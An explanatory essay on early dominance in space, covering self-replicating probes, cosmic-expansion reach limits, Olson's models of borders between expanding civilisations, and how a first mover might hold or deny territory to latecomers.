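# Early dominance in space and the share of the future left to later civilisations

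## What does it mean for an early power to fix the future of a region of space?

Early dominance in space is a hypothetical situation in which the first civilisation to expand through a region gains enough control to decide how anyone who comes later may use it. The region could be one galaxy or several billion. An "early power" is the civilisation or single agent that gains this control. A "latecomer" is a civilisation that can expand only after an early power has begun to. Humanity has not settled anywhere beyond Earth, so we are latecomers if an early power already exists near us.

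Suppose a civilisation starts expanding a hundred million years before we can. By the time we can start, it has settled every galaxy its ships have had time to reach, sent ships towards the rest, and decided how each galaxy will be used. If its ships average 80 per cent of light speed, the settled territory is a ball with a radius of 80 million light years. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) uses an average density of about 900 galaxies in a cube 100 million light years on a side, which would give this civilisation roughly 2,000 galaxies. That is a tiny part of the universe, and a hundred million years is less than 1 per cent of the universe's age. The effect on us depends on where we are in relation to the ball and to the ships already in flight.

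We may live in a region whose future an early power has already fixed. If so, that power could control the Milky Way before we could leave our own star, and we get whatever it allows us. We might not know, because a civilisation could expand without changing how the sky looks and still prevent rivals from growing strong.

We may instead be outside the early power's territory but have our expansion limited by it. If the early power's home is 200 million light years away, its ships arrive here 150 million years from now. That is ample time for us to settle the Milky Way and many of its neighbours, but the early power's ships will reach some galaxies in its direction before ours do. How much is left for us depends on geometry and on whose ships are faster. Delay makes our position worse, and a civilisation that stays at home for those 150 million years ends up inside the territory.

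A latecomer may be permanently beyond an early power's reach, because the expansion of the universe prevents the power's ships from ever reaching the latecomer or anything the latecomer could reach. Such a latecomer loses nothing to the early power, but cannot trade with it in any ordinary way either.

### Self-replicating probes

An early power could start with a small fleet if its probes could copy themselves. A self-replicating probe, often called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material at each destination. If every probe makes ten successors, the twelfth generation outnumbers the Milky Way's 250 billion or so stars. Without copying, a small fleet would be too slow. In the simulations of *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009), four ordinary probes took about 12 billion years to explore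 a quarter of the galaxy, and eight took about 3 billion. A fleet of 256 probes, each carrying 256 smaller ones, needed only 40 to 60 million years.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out a design for spreading between galaxies. Machines take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the job takes about 31 years. The swarm then powers fixed launchers, so a probe has to carry fuel only for stopping. On arrival, the payload lands on a planet or an asteroid, builds its own collectors and launches probes at the stars of its new galaxy. The builders aim probes directly at every reachable galaxy instead of sending them from one galaxy to the next, because a longer flight requires little more than extra waiting.

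| Launch speed | Rocket used for stopping | Mass at launch | Farthest reach | Galaxies in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million |
| 80% | nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million |
| 99% | antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion |

These masses assume a payload of 30 grams, a guess based on nature, where the smallest acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into a tree. Of the three launches, the one that needs the most energy would then take six hours of the Sun's output. With a 500-tonne payload, the size of Robert Freitas's conservative 1980 design, it would take 11,400 years of that output. Even that is short on a cosmic scale, so the guess about size hardly matters. The assumption about dust matters more, and Armstrong and Sandberg name it, along with rocket efficiency,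 as the weakest part of the design. They say that ten times as many large dust particles would make it hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies.

Settling a single galaxy is less demanding, and quick compared with the age of a galaxy like the Milky Way, which is around 10 billion years old. Estimates for slow ships range from 50 million to a billion years. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, allows 10 million years, which he considers ample. Even at the slowest estimate, a civilisation with a billion-year lead could have finished before its neighbour began.

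### Where the question came from

That mismatch between settlement time and galactic age was first used to argue that nobody else is out there. Michael Hart based his 1975 argument on the absence of extraterrestrials from the Solar System, which he called "Fact A", according to *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (2012). Frank Tipler added self-replicating probes in 1980. He restated the argument in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), reasoning that most intelligent species would be billions of years older than ours and that almost any motive would lead one of them to launch a single probe. The probe's descendants would then spread through the galaxy, so "if they existed, they'd be here".

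Carl Sagan and William Newman objected that Tipler's figure of about 300 million years for exploring the galaxy was too optimistic, given the mass that the probes would consume. Freitas instead attacked the premise that the Solar System contains no probes, since nobody has searched it well enough to know. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) discusses this point. Freitas's objection seems to me harder to answer, because even a slower spread would fit many times into the galaxy's history.

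[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Freitas's objection is the harder one to answer, since a slower spread would still fit many times into the galaxy's history."]

Wiley (2011) revived the probe argument in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, and Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, credits him with showing that some of the criticisms had little merit. Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) had already drawn attention to the stakes by asking what a civilisation forgoes when it delays using the stars within its reach. Later models of many expanding civilisations, including Olson's and Robin Hanson's, raised the question of how space is divided among them.

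### The reachable universe

Space between groups of galaxies is stretching, and the stretching is speeding up. Cosmologists therefore often use co-moving distance, which they measure on a grid that stretches with the universe, so that galaxies stay roughly at fixed points. They set the grid to match ordinary distance today. If a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to its present size, light leaving now can cover a co-moving distance of

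r = c ∫ dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future.

In the standard model of cosmology, lengths will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light will then cross half as much of the grid in each such period as in the one before, so the total it can cross is finite, just as the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes 2. Ord calculates the limit as 16.5 billion light years. The sphere of that radius is the reachable universe (he calls it the "affectable universe"), and it holds about 20 billion galaxies with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Armstrong and Sandberg's totals are lower, partly because they count only bright galaxies and partly because they assume coasting probes, which expansion slows.

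How much of space a power can reach depends heavily on the speed of its ships. Ships that maintain 10 per cent of light speed can reach a tenth of the distance, and so a thousandth of the volume, that ships travelling at close to light speed can. Below about 0.2 per cent of light speed, a ship starting from Earth's position cannot escape the Milky Way.

The reachable universe also shrinks by about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion. A delay of a hundred million years puts about 2 per cent of the total out of reach, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent. In the case of the civilisation with a hundred-million-year lead, then, we lose very little to cosmic expansion, and the main limit on our share is the other civilisation. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, remain within reach.

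A civilisation more than 16.5 billion light years away cannot affect Earth by anything it does from now on. It could still take galaxies that we might have settled if it is within 33 billion light years, the distance at which its reachable universe and ours stop overlapping. A head start of a hundred million years adds only about a hundred million light years to either distance.

All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant, but it may not. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey of almost 50 million galaxies, which suggest that dark energy is weakening. The team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the cosmologist George Efstathiou is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI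 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) finds the evidence for weakening compelling, and in one model it examines, the data favour a future that may end in collapse. A second project, the Dark Energy Survey, has not settled the matter. Its former science co-chair, Ofer Lahav, says the headline results support constant dark energy (STFC, *Scientists release most detailed analysis on expanding Universe*), while Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results do not quite fit the leading theory.

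If the acceleration of the expansion weakened but continued, little would change, because the number of galaxies within reach would still be finite. Ord notes that this limit would disappear if the universe kept expanding without accelerating. An early power could then eventually reach any latecomer. If the universe collapsed, every civilisation would eventually lose its holdings.

### Holding territory and keeping a plan

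*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, and it may contain a great variety of people with different aims. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent aliens within reach. By this definition, an early power with a hemmed-in neighbour is a singleton only if that neighbour cannot threaten it.

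Lock-in means that one set of goals or rules governs a region for a very long time and is very hard for others to change. A singleton might produce lock-in, and Bostrom thinks a singleton could be stable forever if surveillance and mind-control technology became good enough. But either can exist without the other. A world republic that rewrites its aims every century is a singleton without lock-in, while ten thousand isolated galaxies that all follow the same ancient instructions are locked in with no agency above them.

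A ship can travel at most 8.2 billion light years out and still return or send a signal home, and only about 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies lie within that distance. An early power can give instructions at launch to settlers bound for more distant galaxies, but it can never learn how their settlements turned out. Eventually, each group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others.

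To fix a region's future, an early power must therefore keep its plan in place as well as hold the territory. Even at light speed, reaching half of the available galaxies takes 30 billion years, and Ord warns that a civilisation's values could drift so far over such spans that something very different replaces it. Armstrong and Sandberg are more hopeful, because with direct launches as few as two rounds of settlement separate the founders from their last colony, which leaves little room for gradual change between generations of colonies. This addresses drift during the spread, but does not show that a colony would follow its instructions for billions of years after landing. If it did not, latecomers would still find the galaxy occupied, but by owners whose goals nobody had fixed in advance.

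### Reasoning from our own existence

How likely it is that an early power exists depends partly on what we can infer from our own existence. Suppose we start with two equally likely hypotheses about how many civilisations ever reach our stage in some region, 10 or 100.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers like us they imply. It therefore favours the crowded hypothesis by 100 to 10, which raises that hypothesis's probability from 50 to about 91 per cent.

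The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that one should reason as if drawn at random from the observers in a reference class, here all civilisations at our stage in the region. Our existence alone leaves the odds even, because both hypotheses include such civilisations. Suppose we then learn that we are among the first ten to arise. This was certain on the sparse hypothesis and had a 1 in 10 chance on the crowded one, so the probability of the sparse hypothesis rises to about 91 per cent. Someone using SIA would start with odds of 10 to 1 for the crowded hypothesis, make the same adjustment and return to even odds.

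SSA depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Olson makes a similar assumption when he treats humanity's date of arrival as typical of all human-stage civilisations that ever appear in galaxies nobody has taken over. Early powers shrink that class, because no new civilisation of our kind can arise in a galaxy they have filled. A typical member of the class must therefore arrive earlier if there are more early powers or if they spread faster.

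## How much room does a head start leave for a second civilisation?

If two civilisations with equally fast ships expand towards each other, they end up with a fixed border between them. Olson (2017) worked out where that border lies in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*. In his scenario, a latecomer is about to launch its first ships when it sees another civilisation begin to expand, far across the universe. The latecomer can still get a billion galaxies, but this may be less than a fifth of what it would have had alone.

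### Where the border lies

Olson treats galaxies as evenly spread, a fair approximation over distances above about 250 million light years. Both civilisations expand in every direction at the same speed v, a fixed fraction of light speed on the co-moving grid. Whichever reaches a place first owns everything there, and the two neither share resources nor fight over them.

The two homes are a distance 2C apart, and the early power's territory has radius 2A when the latecomer starts. This radius must be smaller than 2C, because otherwise the early power would already hold the latecomer's home.

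From then on, both fronts cross the same amount of the grid every year. When the latecomer's ships are a distance s from home, the early power's ships are 2A + s from theirs. The two fleets therefore arrive together at any galaxy that is exactly 2A farther from the early power's home than from the latecomer's. If r₁ is the galaxy's distance from the early power's home and r₂ its distance from the latecomer's, the border consists of the points where

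r₁ − r₂ = 2A.

Every point on the border is farther from one home than from the other by the same amount, so the border is a hyperbola in two dimensions and a hyperboloid in three. The hyperboloid is a bowl-shaped surface that bends around the latecomer's home and opens away from the early power. With no head start, the border would be a flat plane halfway between the homes. The longer the head start, the more tightly the bowl curves around the latecomer's home.

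Suppose the latecomer starts just as it first sees the early power begin. The light it sees has crossed the whole distance 2C. Ships that left at the same moment as that light have covered a fraction v of the distance, so 2A = 2vC, or A = vC. At half the speed of light, as Ord points out, the early power is already halfway to the latecomer by then. At 90 per cent, it has only a tenth of the way left.

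We can then work out how far the latecomer gets in each direction. If θ is the angle between its course and the direction of the early power's home, its ships meet the border at a distance of

C(1 − v²) / (v + cos θ).

For homes 3 billion light years apart and ships at half light speed, the border is 0.75 billion light years away in the direction of the early power and 2.25 billion at right angles to that. At wider angles the distance grows, becoming infinite when v + cos θ falls to zero. Beyond that angle there is no border. The open directions form a cone pointing directly away from the early power and make up (1 − v)/2 of all directions.

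### How much the latecomer gets

Cosmic expansion limits the latecomer's reach even in an open direction. Let X be the greatest distance that light leaving now can ever cover, which Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calls a "travel distance budget". The 2017 model puts X at 16.7 billion light years, slightly above Ord's 16.5 billion because it uses slightly different cosmological measurements. Ships at speed v can reach a distance of vX. The latecomer's final volume is the part of the bowl within that distance:

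V₂ = (π/3)(1 − v) [2v³X³ + 3C(1 + v)v²X² − C³(1 − v)²(1 + v)].

The first term in the brackets matters most. On its own, it gives the volume of the whole sphere the latecomer could have settled, multiplied by (1 − v)/2, the fraction of directions that stay open. The next term adds the room due to the distance between the two homes, and the last is a small correction.

With C = 1.5, X = 16.7 and v = 0.5, and distances in gigalight-years (billions of light years), the terms in the brackets are about 1,164, 471 and −1, which add up to 1,634. Multiplying by π/6 gives the latecomer a volume of 855 cubic gigalight-years. If it had been alone, it would have had a sphere with a radius of 8.35 gigalight-years and a volume of 2,439 cubic gigalight-years, so it gets 35 per cent of the volume it would otherwise have had.

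The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and converts volumes into numbers of galaxies using Ord's average density, which comes to 900,000 galaxies per cubic gigalight-year.

| Speed of both sides | Latecomer's volume (cubic gigalight-years) | Volume if alone | Share of that volume | (1 − v)/2 | Latecomer's galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of light speed | 290 | 527 | 55% | 35% | 260 million |
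| 50% | 855 | 2,439 | 35% | 25% | 770 million |
| 75% | 1,352 | 8,230 | 16% | 12.5% | 1.2 billion |
| 90% | 913 | 14,222 | 6% | 5% | 820 million |
| 99% | 120 | 18,930 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 110 million |

Olson's matching formula for the early power gives it about 4 times as much territory as the latecomer at half the speed of light, 9 times at 75 per cent and 25 times at 90 per cent.

### Why faster ships eventually hurt the latecomer

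Faster ships increase the volume the latecomer can reach, which grows with v³. But they also mean that the early power is closer by the time anyone can see it, so the fraction of open directions shrinks with 1 − v. If we ignore the distance between the homes, the latecomer's volume is proportional to v³(1 − v), which is greatest at 75 per cent of light speed. With the homes 3 billion light years apart, the peak moves to about 74 per cent.

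In the model, v is a technological limit that both sides share. A latecomer that flew more slowly than it could, while the early power did not, would lose more. The best speed is the shared limit that would favour a latecomer most, not a speed it should choose for itself.

If neither civilisation can travel faster than about 8 per cent of the speed of light, the early one takes nothing from the later one. Cosmic expansion prevents them from ever meeting, although they eventually see each other.

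Olson calls his results best cases because he assumes that the latecomer sees the early power at the very beginning of its expansion and that no other civilisation is approaching unseen. A warning is also least likely in the high-speed cases. A latecomer can see an early power coming only after its light arrives and before its ships do, and at 99 per cent of light speed there is hardly any time between the two.

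### Why distance matters little and delay matters a lot

Olson finds that the distance to an early power affects how much room it leaves us less than we might expect. Moving the early power from just outside our supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to 8 billion light years away less than doubles the latecomer's final volume over a wide range of speeds. He treats 8 billion light years as the greatest plausible distance, because any farther away we would be seeing a time before advanced life could have evolved. At 75 per cent of light speed, his formula gives the latecomer about 1,060 cubic gigalight-years if the early power's home is 300 million light years away and 1,890 if it is 8 billion light years away.

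A more distant civilisation must have started earlier for us to see it now, so its head start grows in proportion to its distance. The width of the open cone therefore depends only on v. The extra distance helps the latecomer mainly on the side facing the early power, where the latecomer has the least room.

For a fixed head start, a greater distance between the two homes leaves us a larger share. The fraction of open directions is (1 − A/C)/2, where A/C is the radius of the early power's territory divided by the distance between the homes. If the civilisation with a hundred-million-year lead and ships at 80 per cent of light speed began 200 million light years away, its territory would now have a radius of 80 million light years. A/C would then be 0.4, and we could keep about 30 per cent of what we would have had alone. At twice the distance, we could keep about 40 per cent. These percentages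 are rough, because the distances are near or below the smallest at which Olson's smooth picture works well.

If we waited 75 million years before starting, the radius of the nearer territory would grow to 140 million light years and our share would fall to about 15 per cent. Ord thinks that a civilisation with the universe to itself should accept a year's delay for an improvement of even one part in 5 billion in ship speed or in the chance of surviving to launch. With this neighbour, we would lose about one part in 150 million for each year of delay, more than thirty times the loss from cosmic expansion alone. But we would not know the neighbour was there, because light from its first ships would take another 100 million years to reach us. By then our share would be down to 10 per cent.

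### Two early powers

A second early power can restrict a latecomer far more than the first does. Olson calls a latecomer "trapped" if it meets a border in every direction before reaching the limit set by cosmic expansion. A single early power with equally fast ships cannot trap a latecomer, because it always leaves open a cone of directions. With two early powers, the latecomer avoids being trapped only if some direction lies inside both cones.

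Suppose the two early powers appear 90 degrees apart in the latecomer's sky, both 3 billion light years away and both just starting to expand. The centre lines of the two open cones are then also 90 degrees apart, so the cones overlap only if each extends more than 45 degrees from its centre line. The edge of a cone lies at the angle whose cosine is v, so v must be below 0.71. Olson calculates a slightly higher threshold of 0.758, because some borders are so far away that the latecomer's ships would never have reached them.

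The threshold falls as the early powers move farther apart in the sky:

| Angle between the early powers | Speed above which they trap the latecomer |
|---|---|
| 60° | 89% of light speed |
| 90° | 76% |
| 120° | 60% |
| 180° | 29% |

Above the threshold, the losses are severe. At 90 per cent of light speed and 90 degrees' separation, the latecomer can travel at most 1.5 billion light years in any direction, a tenth of the distance its ships could otherwise cover. Its territory would fit in a ball with a thousandth of the volume it could have had alone, containing about 12 million galaxies. A latecomer next to a single early power keeps 820 million.

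### When many civilisations are expanding

Seeing two civilisations start at the right moment would be an odd coincidence. In a universe with many expanders, most latecomers would find neighbours at every stage of growth. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, modelled this situation by letting civilisations appear at random places and grow as spheres until they meet. The fraction of space that nobody has taken by time t is

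g(t) = exp[−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′].

Here f(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilisations appear at time t′, and V(t′, t) is the volume of the sphere that one of them would fill by time t if nothing blocked it. The integral is the average number of spheres that would cover a given point, and the exponential gives the probability that none would. An average of one leaves 37 per cent of space free, and an average of three leaves 5 per cent.

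Olson calculates a civilisation's final volume by following its growing sphere and counting only the part of each new shell that is still free. He defines first-mover advantage as the average final volume of an early starter divided by that of a later one.

In his default scenario, ships travel at half the speed of light and roughly one civilisation appears per 90 million galaxies every billion years. The universe is already 88 per cent full today. A civilisation that starts now gets an average of 0.31 cubic gigalight-years, or about 280,000 galaxies. A very early one gets several hundred times that volume, which requires only about seven times the radius. If there were only one earlier civilisation, the same newcomer would get 855 cubic gigalight-years, nearly 3,000 times what it gets in the default scenario.

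Early civilisations have an advantage because free space disappears quickly. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses a simpler form of the same mathematics. If we ignore cosmic expansion and assume that civilisations appear at a steady rate, its integral grows with the fourth power of the time since civilisations could first appear. Space then goes from 10 to 90 per cent full while that time little more than doubles. A civilisation that starts when nearly all space is free may find most of it taken before its own territory has grown large.

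Olson chose the default scenario for its convenient timescales and does not present it as the most likely one. Civilisations may appear much less often than it assumes, in which case a latecomer's prospects would be closer to those in the two-civilisation case, or better.

### Unequal speeds

The two-civilisation model depends most on the assumption that both sides are equally fast. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, defends it by arguing that the resources needed to go faster must rise steeply at some point. Engineers are already studying probes that would fly at 20 per cent of light speed, and the resources needed become infinite before light speed. Any mature civilisation that wants as many resources as possible should therefore end up close to the same practical limit.

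That argument supports nearly equal speeds, but small differences have large effects over such distances. Suppose that an early power 3 billion light years away flies at 75 per cent of light speed. If the latecomer's ships are equally fast, they are first to about 15 per cent of the most distant places they could ever reach. At 80 per cent of light speed, they are first to about 31 per cent. At 70 per cent, they are first to none, so a single early power has trapped the latecomer. This calculation assumes that each side's ships can fly past galaxies the other already holds.

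Speed can also make up for rarity. In the 2015 model, the space a type of civilisation takes depends on how often it appears multiplied by the cube of its speed. Expanders at 1 per cent of light speed would have to appear 125,000 times as often as expanders at 50 per cent to compete on equal terms, leaving aside the time they take to settle.

A latecomer could in principle benefit from better technology than the early power had when it launched its first ships. This cannot happen in Olson's 2015 model, which assumes that every civilisation reaches the limits of technology before it expands. If that assumption is wrong, a latecomer might have faster ships. The early power could keep improving its ships too, but new designs sent from home could have to travel billions of light years to reach its frontier.

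### Shared borders and steady fronts

Olson expects a thin border because self-replicating probes should fill a galaxy in less time than they need to cross the space between galaxies. The second side to reach a galaxy would then rarely find it still partly empty. If settling a galaxy takes 10 million years and ships fly at half light speed, the zone where this could happen is about 5 million light years thick at its narrowest. That is tiny compared with the 750 million light years between the border and the latecomer's home. If settling takes a billion years, the zone is 500 million light years thick and there is no clean border.

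The time it takes to settle a place matters more in a crowded universe. In the 2015 model, a place counts as taken only after the settlers have finished settling it. Olson compares ships that travel at 52 per cent of light speed, with settlement taking 100 million years, to ships that travel at 50 per cent, with settlement taking 10 million. A civilisation that starts early gains more space with the faster ships, but one that starts late, when most of the gaps are small, gains more with the quicker settlement.

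Galaxies form clusters and strings with large voids between them, so Olson also tested whether a front would stay spherical. He took 44,215 galaxies from a computer simulation of the universe and let probes spread from one home galaxy in jumps of up to 60 million light years. The shortest route to a galaxy was on average only 1.1 per cent longer than a straight line, so a smooth sphere is a good approximation for this way of travelling.

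The model works less well for Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches, in which the probes coast all the way. Olson's probes regain full speed at every stop, so at 80 per cent of light speed they get 13.4 billion light years from home, compared with 7.6 billion for coasting probes. If both civilisations could only coast, both would end up with much less space, and the border between them would no longer be an exact hyperboloid.

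### A different cosmic future

The volumes also depend on X, which depends on dark energy. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (Tasinato, 2026) proposes a model in which the acceleration of cosmic expansion is temporary. In its best fits that include supernova data, the acceleration ends between 27 and 92 billion years from now, though the paper treats these dates as extrapolations. After that, there would be no limit to how far a ship could eventually travel. *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?* (Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a model in which the acceleration ends.

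This change would affect the latecomer's share less than its volume. As X grows, the first term in the formula for V₂ dominates and the share approaches (1 − v)/2, or 12.5 per cent at three quarters of light speed. The volume would have no limit if these were the only two civilisations. But Ord expects that in such a universe, however rare civilisations were, each would eventually meet others on all sides and be left with a finite territory.

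### Fighting and trading

Olson's border separates the galaxies each civilisation can reach first, but it determines who keeps them only if both sides respect it. If the early power can capture galaxies that the latecomer has already settled, the border is just where fighting would start. A latecomer that can drive out settlers might likewise win back some of the territory it lost by starting late.

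If the sides are willing to trade, they could exchange galaxies or agree on rules for using them. The border then marks what each side gets if they reach no agreement, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. Each message between homes 3 billion light years apart would use up 3 billion of the 16.6 billion light years available in Olson's 2022 paper, so the homes could send only five messages in total, taking turns, before cosmic expansion cut them off. Settlers on either side of the nearest part of the border could talk far more often, but only after both fleets had arrived.

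## How could an early power keep later civilisations out?

An early power that reaches a region first still has to hold it. It can outgrow its rivals, occupy places before anyone else arrives, stop new civilisations while they are weak, or fight. Once a latecomer has filled a galaxy of its own, fighting is the only method left, and it may not work well.

### How a short lead around one star grows

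An industry that builds copies of itself keeps doubling for as long as material and sunlight last. If it doubles every T years, a producer with a lead of L years stays ahead of an identical rival by a factor of

2^(L/T).

During a four-year lead, an industry that doubles every year grows by a factor of 16, and one that doubles every month grows by a factor of 280 trillion. Mercury is roughly 280 trillion times as massive as a million-tonne factory, so a leader that started with one such factory and doubled its industry every month could have used up a planet before its rival began.

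On one view, rivals first compete for Earth, using advanced AI or self-copying machines. If nobody wins, they compete for the Solar System by capturing the Sun's energy, and if there is still no winner, for the galaxy. One guess based on this view is that events on Earth settle about 70 per cent of the long-term future and events in the Solar System about 30 per cent. On this guess, almost nothing is left for the last stage, because by then several rivals would each command so much energy that none could easily dominate.

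The contest for the Solar System depends on who first builds a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors in orbit around a star. Most of the swarm's growth comes at the end, and in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, machines mine 99 per cent of the material in the last four of the 31 years. In a rough model of a swarm made from asteroids, the first builder has about 80 times its original collecting area after four years and 150 times after five. A rival that starts four years late would need about 80 times the leader's initial investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader began with $500 million. Even with the money, it might not be able to launch that much hardware from Earth.

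The leader could also shade a rival's collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun, up to the point where the heat became too great. It could also limit who leaves the Solar System. If a rival sent a ship straight to Alpha Centauri instead of building a swarm of collectors, the ship might rely on lasers near the Sun to accelerate and brake. Whoever controlled the Solar System could block the beams, leaving the ship too slow or unable to stop.

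One objection is that competitors would not wait four years. Anyone able to build such an industry would know what they would lose by delaying and would start as soon as they could. A leader might hide its start by passing the work off as ordinary asteroid mining, but probably not for long. A more basic objection is that the engineering does not exist. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself in deep space, and the groups working on the parts are small and separate. Developing one quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to keep secret.

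Both objections make a sudden takeover of our own Solar System less likely. They apply less to an early power that began millions of years ago, because it would have had plenty of time for the engineering, and it does not matter to us which of its factions won at home.

### When larger economies grow faster

A lead can also widen because a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, models this with the equation

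Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. If two economies start at 60 and 40, and k is 1/600 per year, the larger reaches 600 after nine years while the smaller reaches 100. After 9.9 years they stand at 6,000 and 118, so the larger has 98 per cent of the total. The equation gives infinite output in the tenth year, which no real economy could reach, but growth might follow this path until it ran into physical limits.

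Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade grow like a single economy. A country would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to outgrow the others. Copying is a bigger problem for the leader, since other countries can adopt technologies without having to invent them. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks secrecy would be easier once AI systems did all the sensitive work. In that case, even a small country with a long enough head start could succeed, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

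The winners might then split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this may refuse to start the process, unless a government, a shared ideology or a binding commitment holds the winners together. If they start anyway and nothing stops the process, it leads towards a singleton.

A country could use space resources to make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country took 90 per cent of the rest while it produced 90 per cent of world output, it would keep that energy even after others matched its technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take more than 60 per cent of the energy.

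RAND, an American policy research organisation, measures a first-mover advantage against what the mover could expect if it waited. By that standard, an actor gains little from moving first if its rivals would not have moved while it waited.

A civilisation confined to one star can't increase its energy supply further once its collectors capture all the star's light. A civilisation at a similar star can then catch up in energy, however late it starts. A head start of a million years therefore gives little more advantage than one of a few thousand, unless the early power has used the time to reach other stars.

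### Occupying places before anyone else

Sending ships to other stars would take little of a star's energy. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Armstrong and Sandberg's lightest design, a 5-kilogram probe, would need a similar amount of energy for our galaxy. Launching 250 billion of these probes at 99 per cent of light speed would take about 7 × 10²⁹ joules, or half an hour of the Sun's output if no energy is lost.

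Since almost any civilisation with a Dyson swarm would have the resources for this, occupation depends more on who arrives first and how quickly they can build defences. A probe that has just landed is weak, and a second arrival a year later might defeat it. After perhaps 20 years, the occupant could have a simple swarm and use part of the star's energy for defence. After another century or more, it might begin star lifting, which is removing gas from the star to use as fuel elsewhere. It could then spread its reactors over a large volume, so an attacker could no longer disable it by striking the area around the star. These times are guesses, but they suggest that an occupant needs a lead of decades rather than millions of years.

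An early power with a long head start reaches almost everywhere more than a century before a later civilisation does. If both travel at half the speed of light, they arrive within a century of each other only in a strip about 50 light years thick at its narrowest.

The early power could occupy a system without using it, by leaving a small garrison and saving the star for later. At 30 grams each, the payloads for every star in the Milky Way would weigh 7.5 million tonnes in total.

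If occupants can easily defend their star systems, the first allocation could last indefinitely. Owners might later trade some systems or give them away, but Forethought argues that the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. A first-come, first-served rule would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest.

### Watching for rivals and suppressing them

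A new civilisation can still arise on a planet inside territory the early power occupies. To keep control, the early power has to notice the newcomer and act before it becomes hard to stop. It might do this through quiet expansion, which means spreading without visible changes and interfering only when a species begins to build industry in space.

The early power would need garrisons close to any place where a later civilisation might arise, because a newcomer could grow before distant forces could respond. With a doubling time of one month, a million-tonne factory could reach the mass of Mercury in about four years, less than the time light takes to reach us from the nearest star beyond the Sun. If the early power's capital were 50,000 light years away, a garrison would wait 100,000 years for a reply to its report. Each garrison would therefore need the authority to act alone, and the early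 power would have to trust it to keep following the plan.

The easiest time to stop a civilisation is before it leaves its planet. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether someone could escape from Earth and then trap everyone else by filling low orbits with debris. The expected number of fatal hits on a rocket is

E = nσvt,

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to them, v is their speed relative to it and t is the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e^(−E). A rocket needs only about eight minutes to cross the most crowded orbits, so today E is roughly one in two million.

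A chain of accidental collisions might make those orbits 500,000 times as dangerous. E would then be 0.25, and 78 per cent of launches would still get through. Forethought estimates that stopping ordinary launches would take around a million tonnes of debris, in the worst sizes and at the worst heights, which is nearly 70 times the mass of everything humans now have in orbit. Better shields would raise the amount needed, and air resistance would gradually bring down the smallest fragments.

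Debris is therefore a poor way to confine a civilisation to its planet, though it could make catching up more expensive. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* notes that better methods may exist and that militaries have probably already studied how to stop missiles as they climb. A garrison using even a small fraction of a star's energy could probably shoot down every rocket.

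Commenters on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog, disagree about how secure such control would be. One points to Afghanistan as a place where weaker people repeatedly made conquest not worthwhile for larger powers. The comparison applies only if the early power wants to govern the later civilisation, because resistance on the ground would not stop a garrison in orbit from destroying rockets. Another commenter argues that if the first civilisation had a long enough lead, the second would develop entirely under its control.

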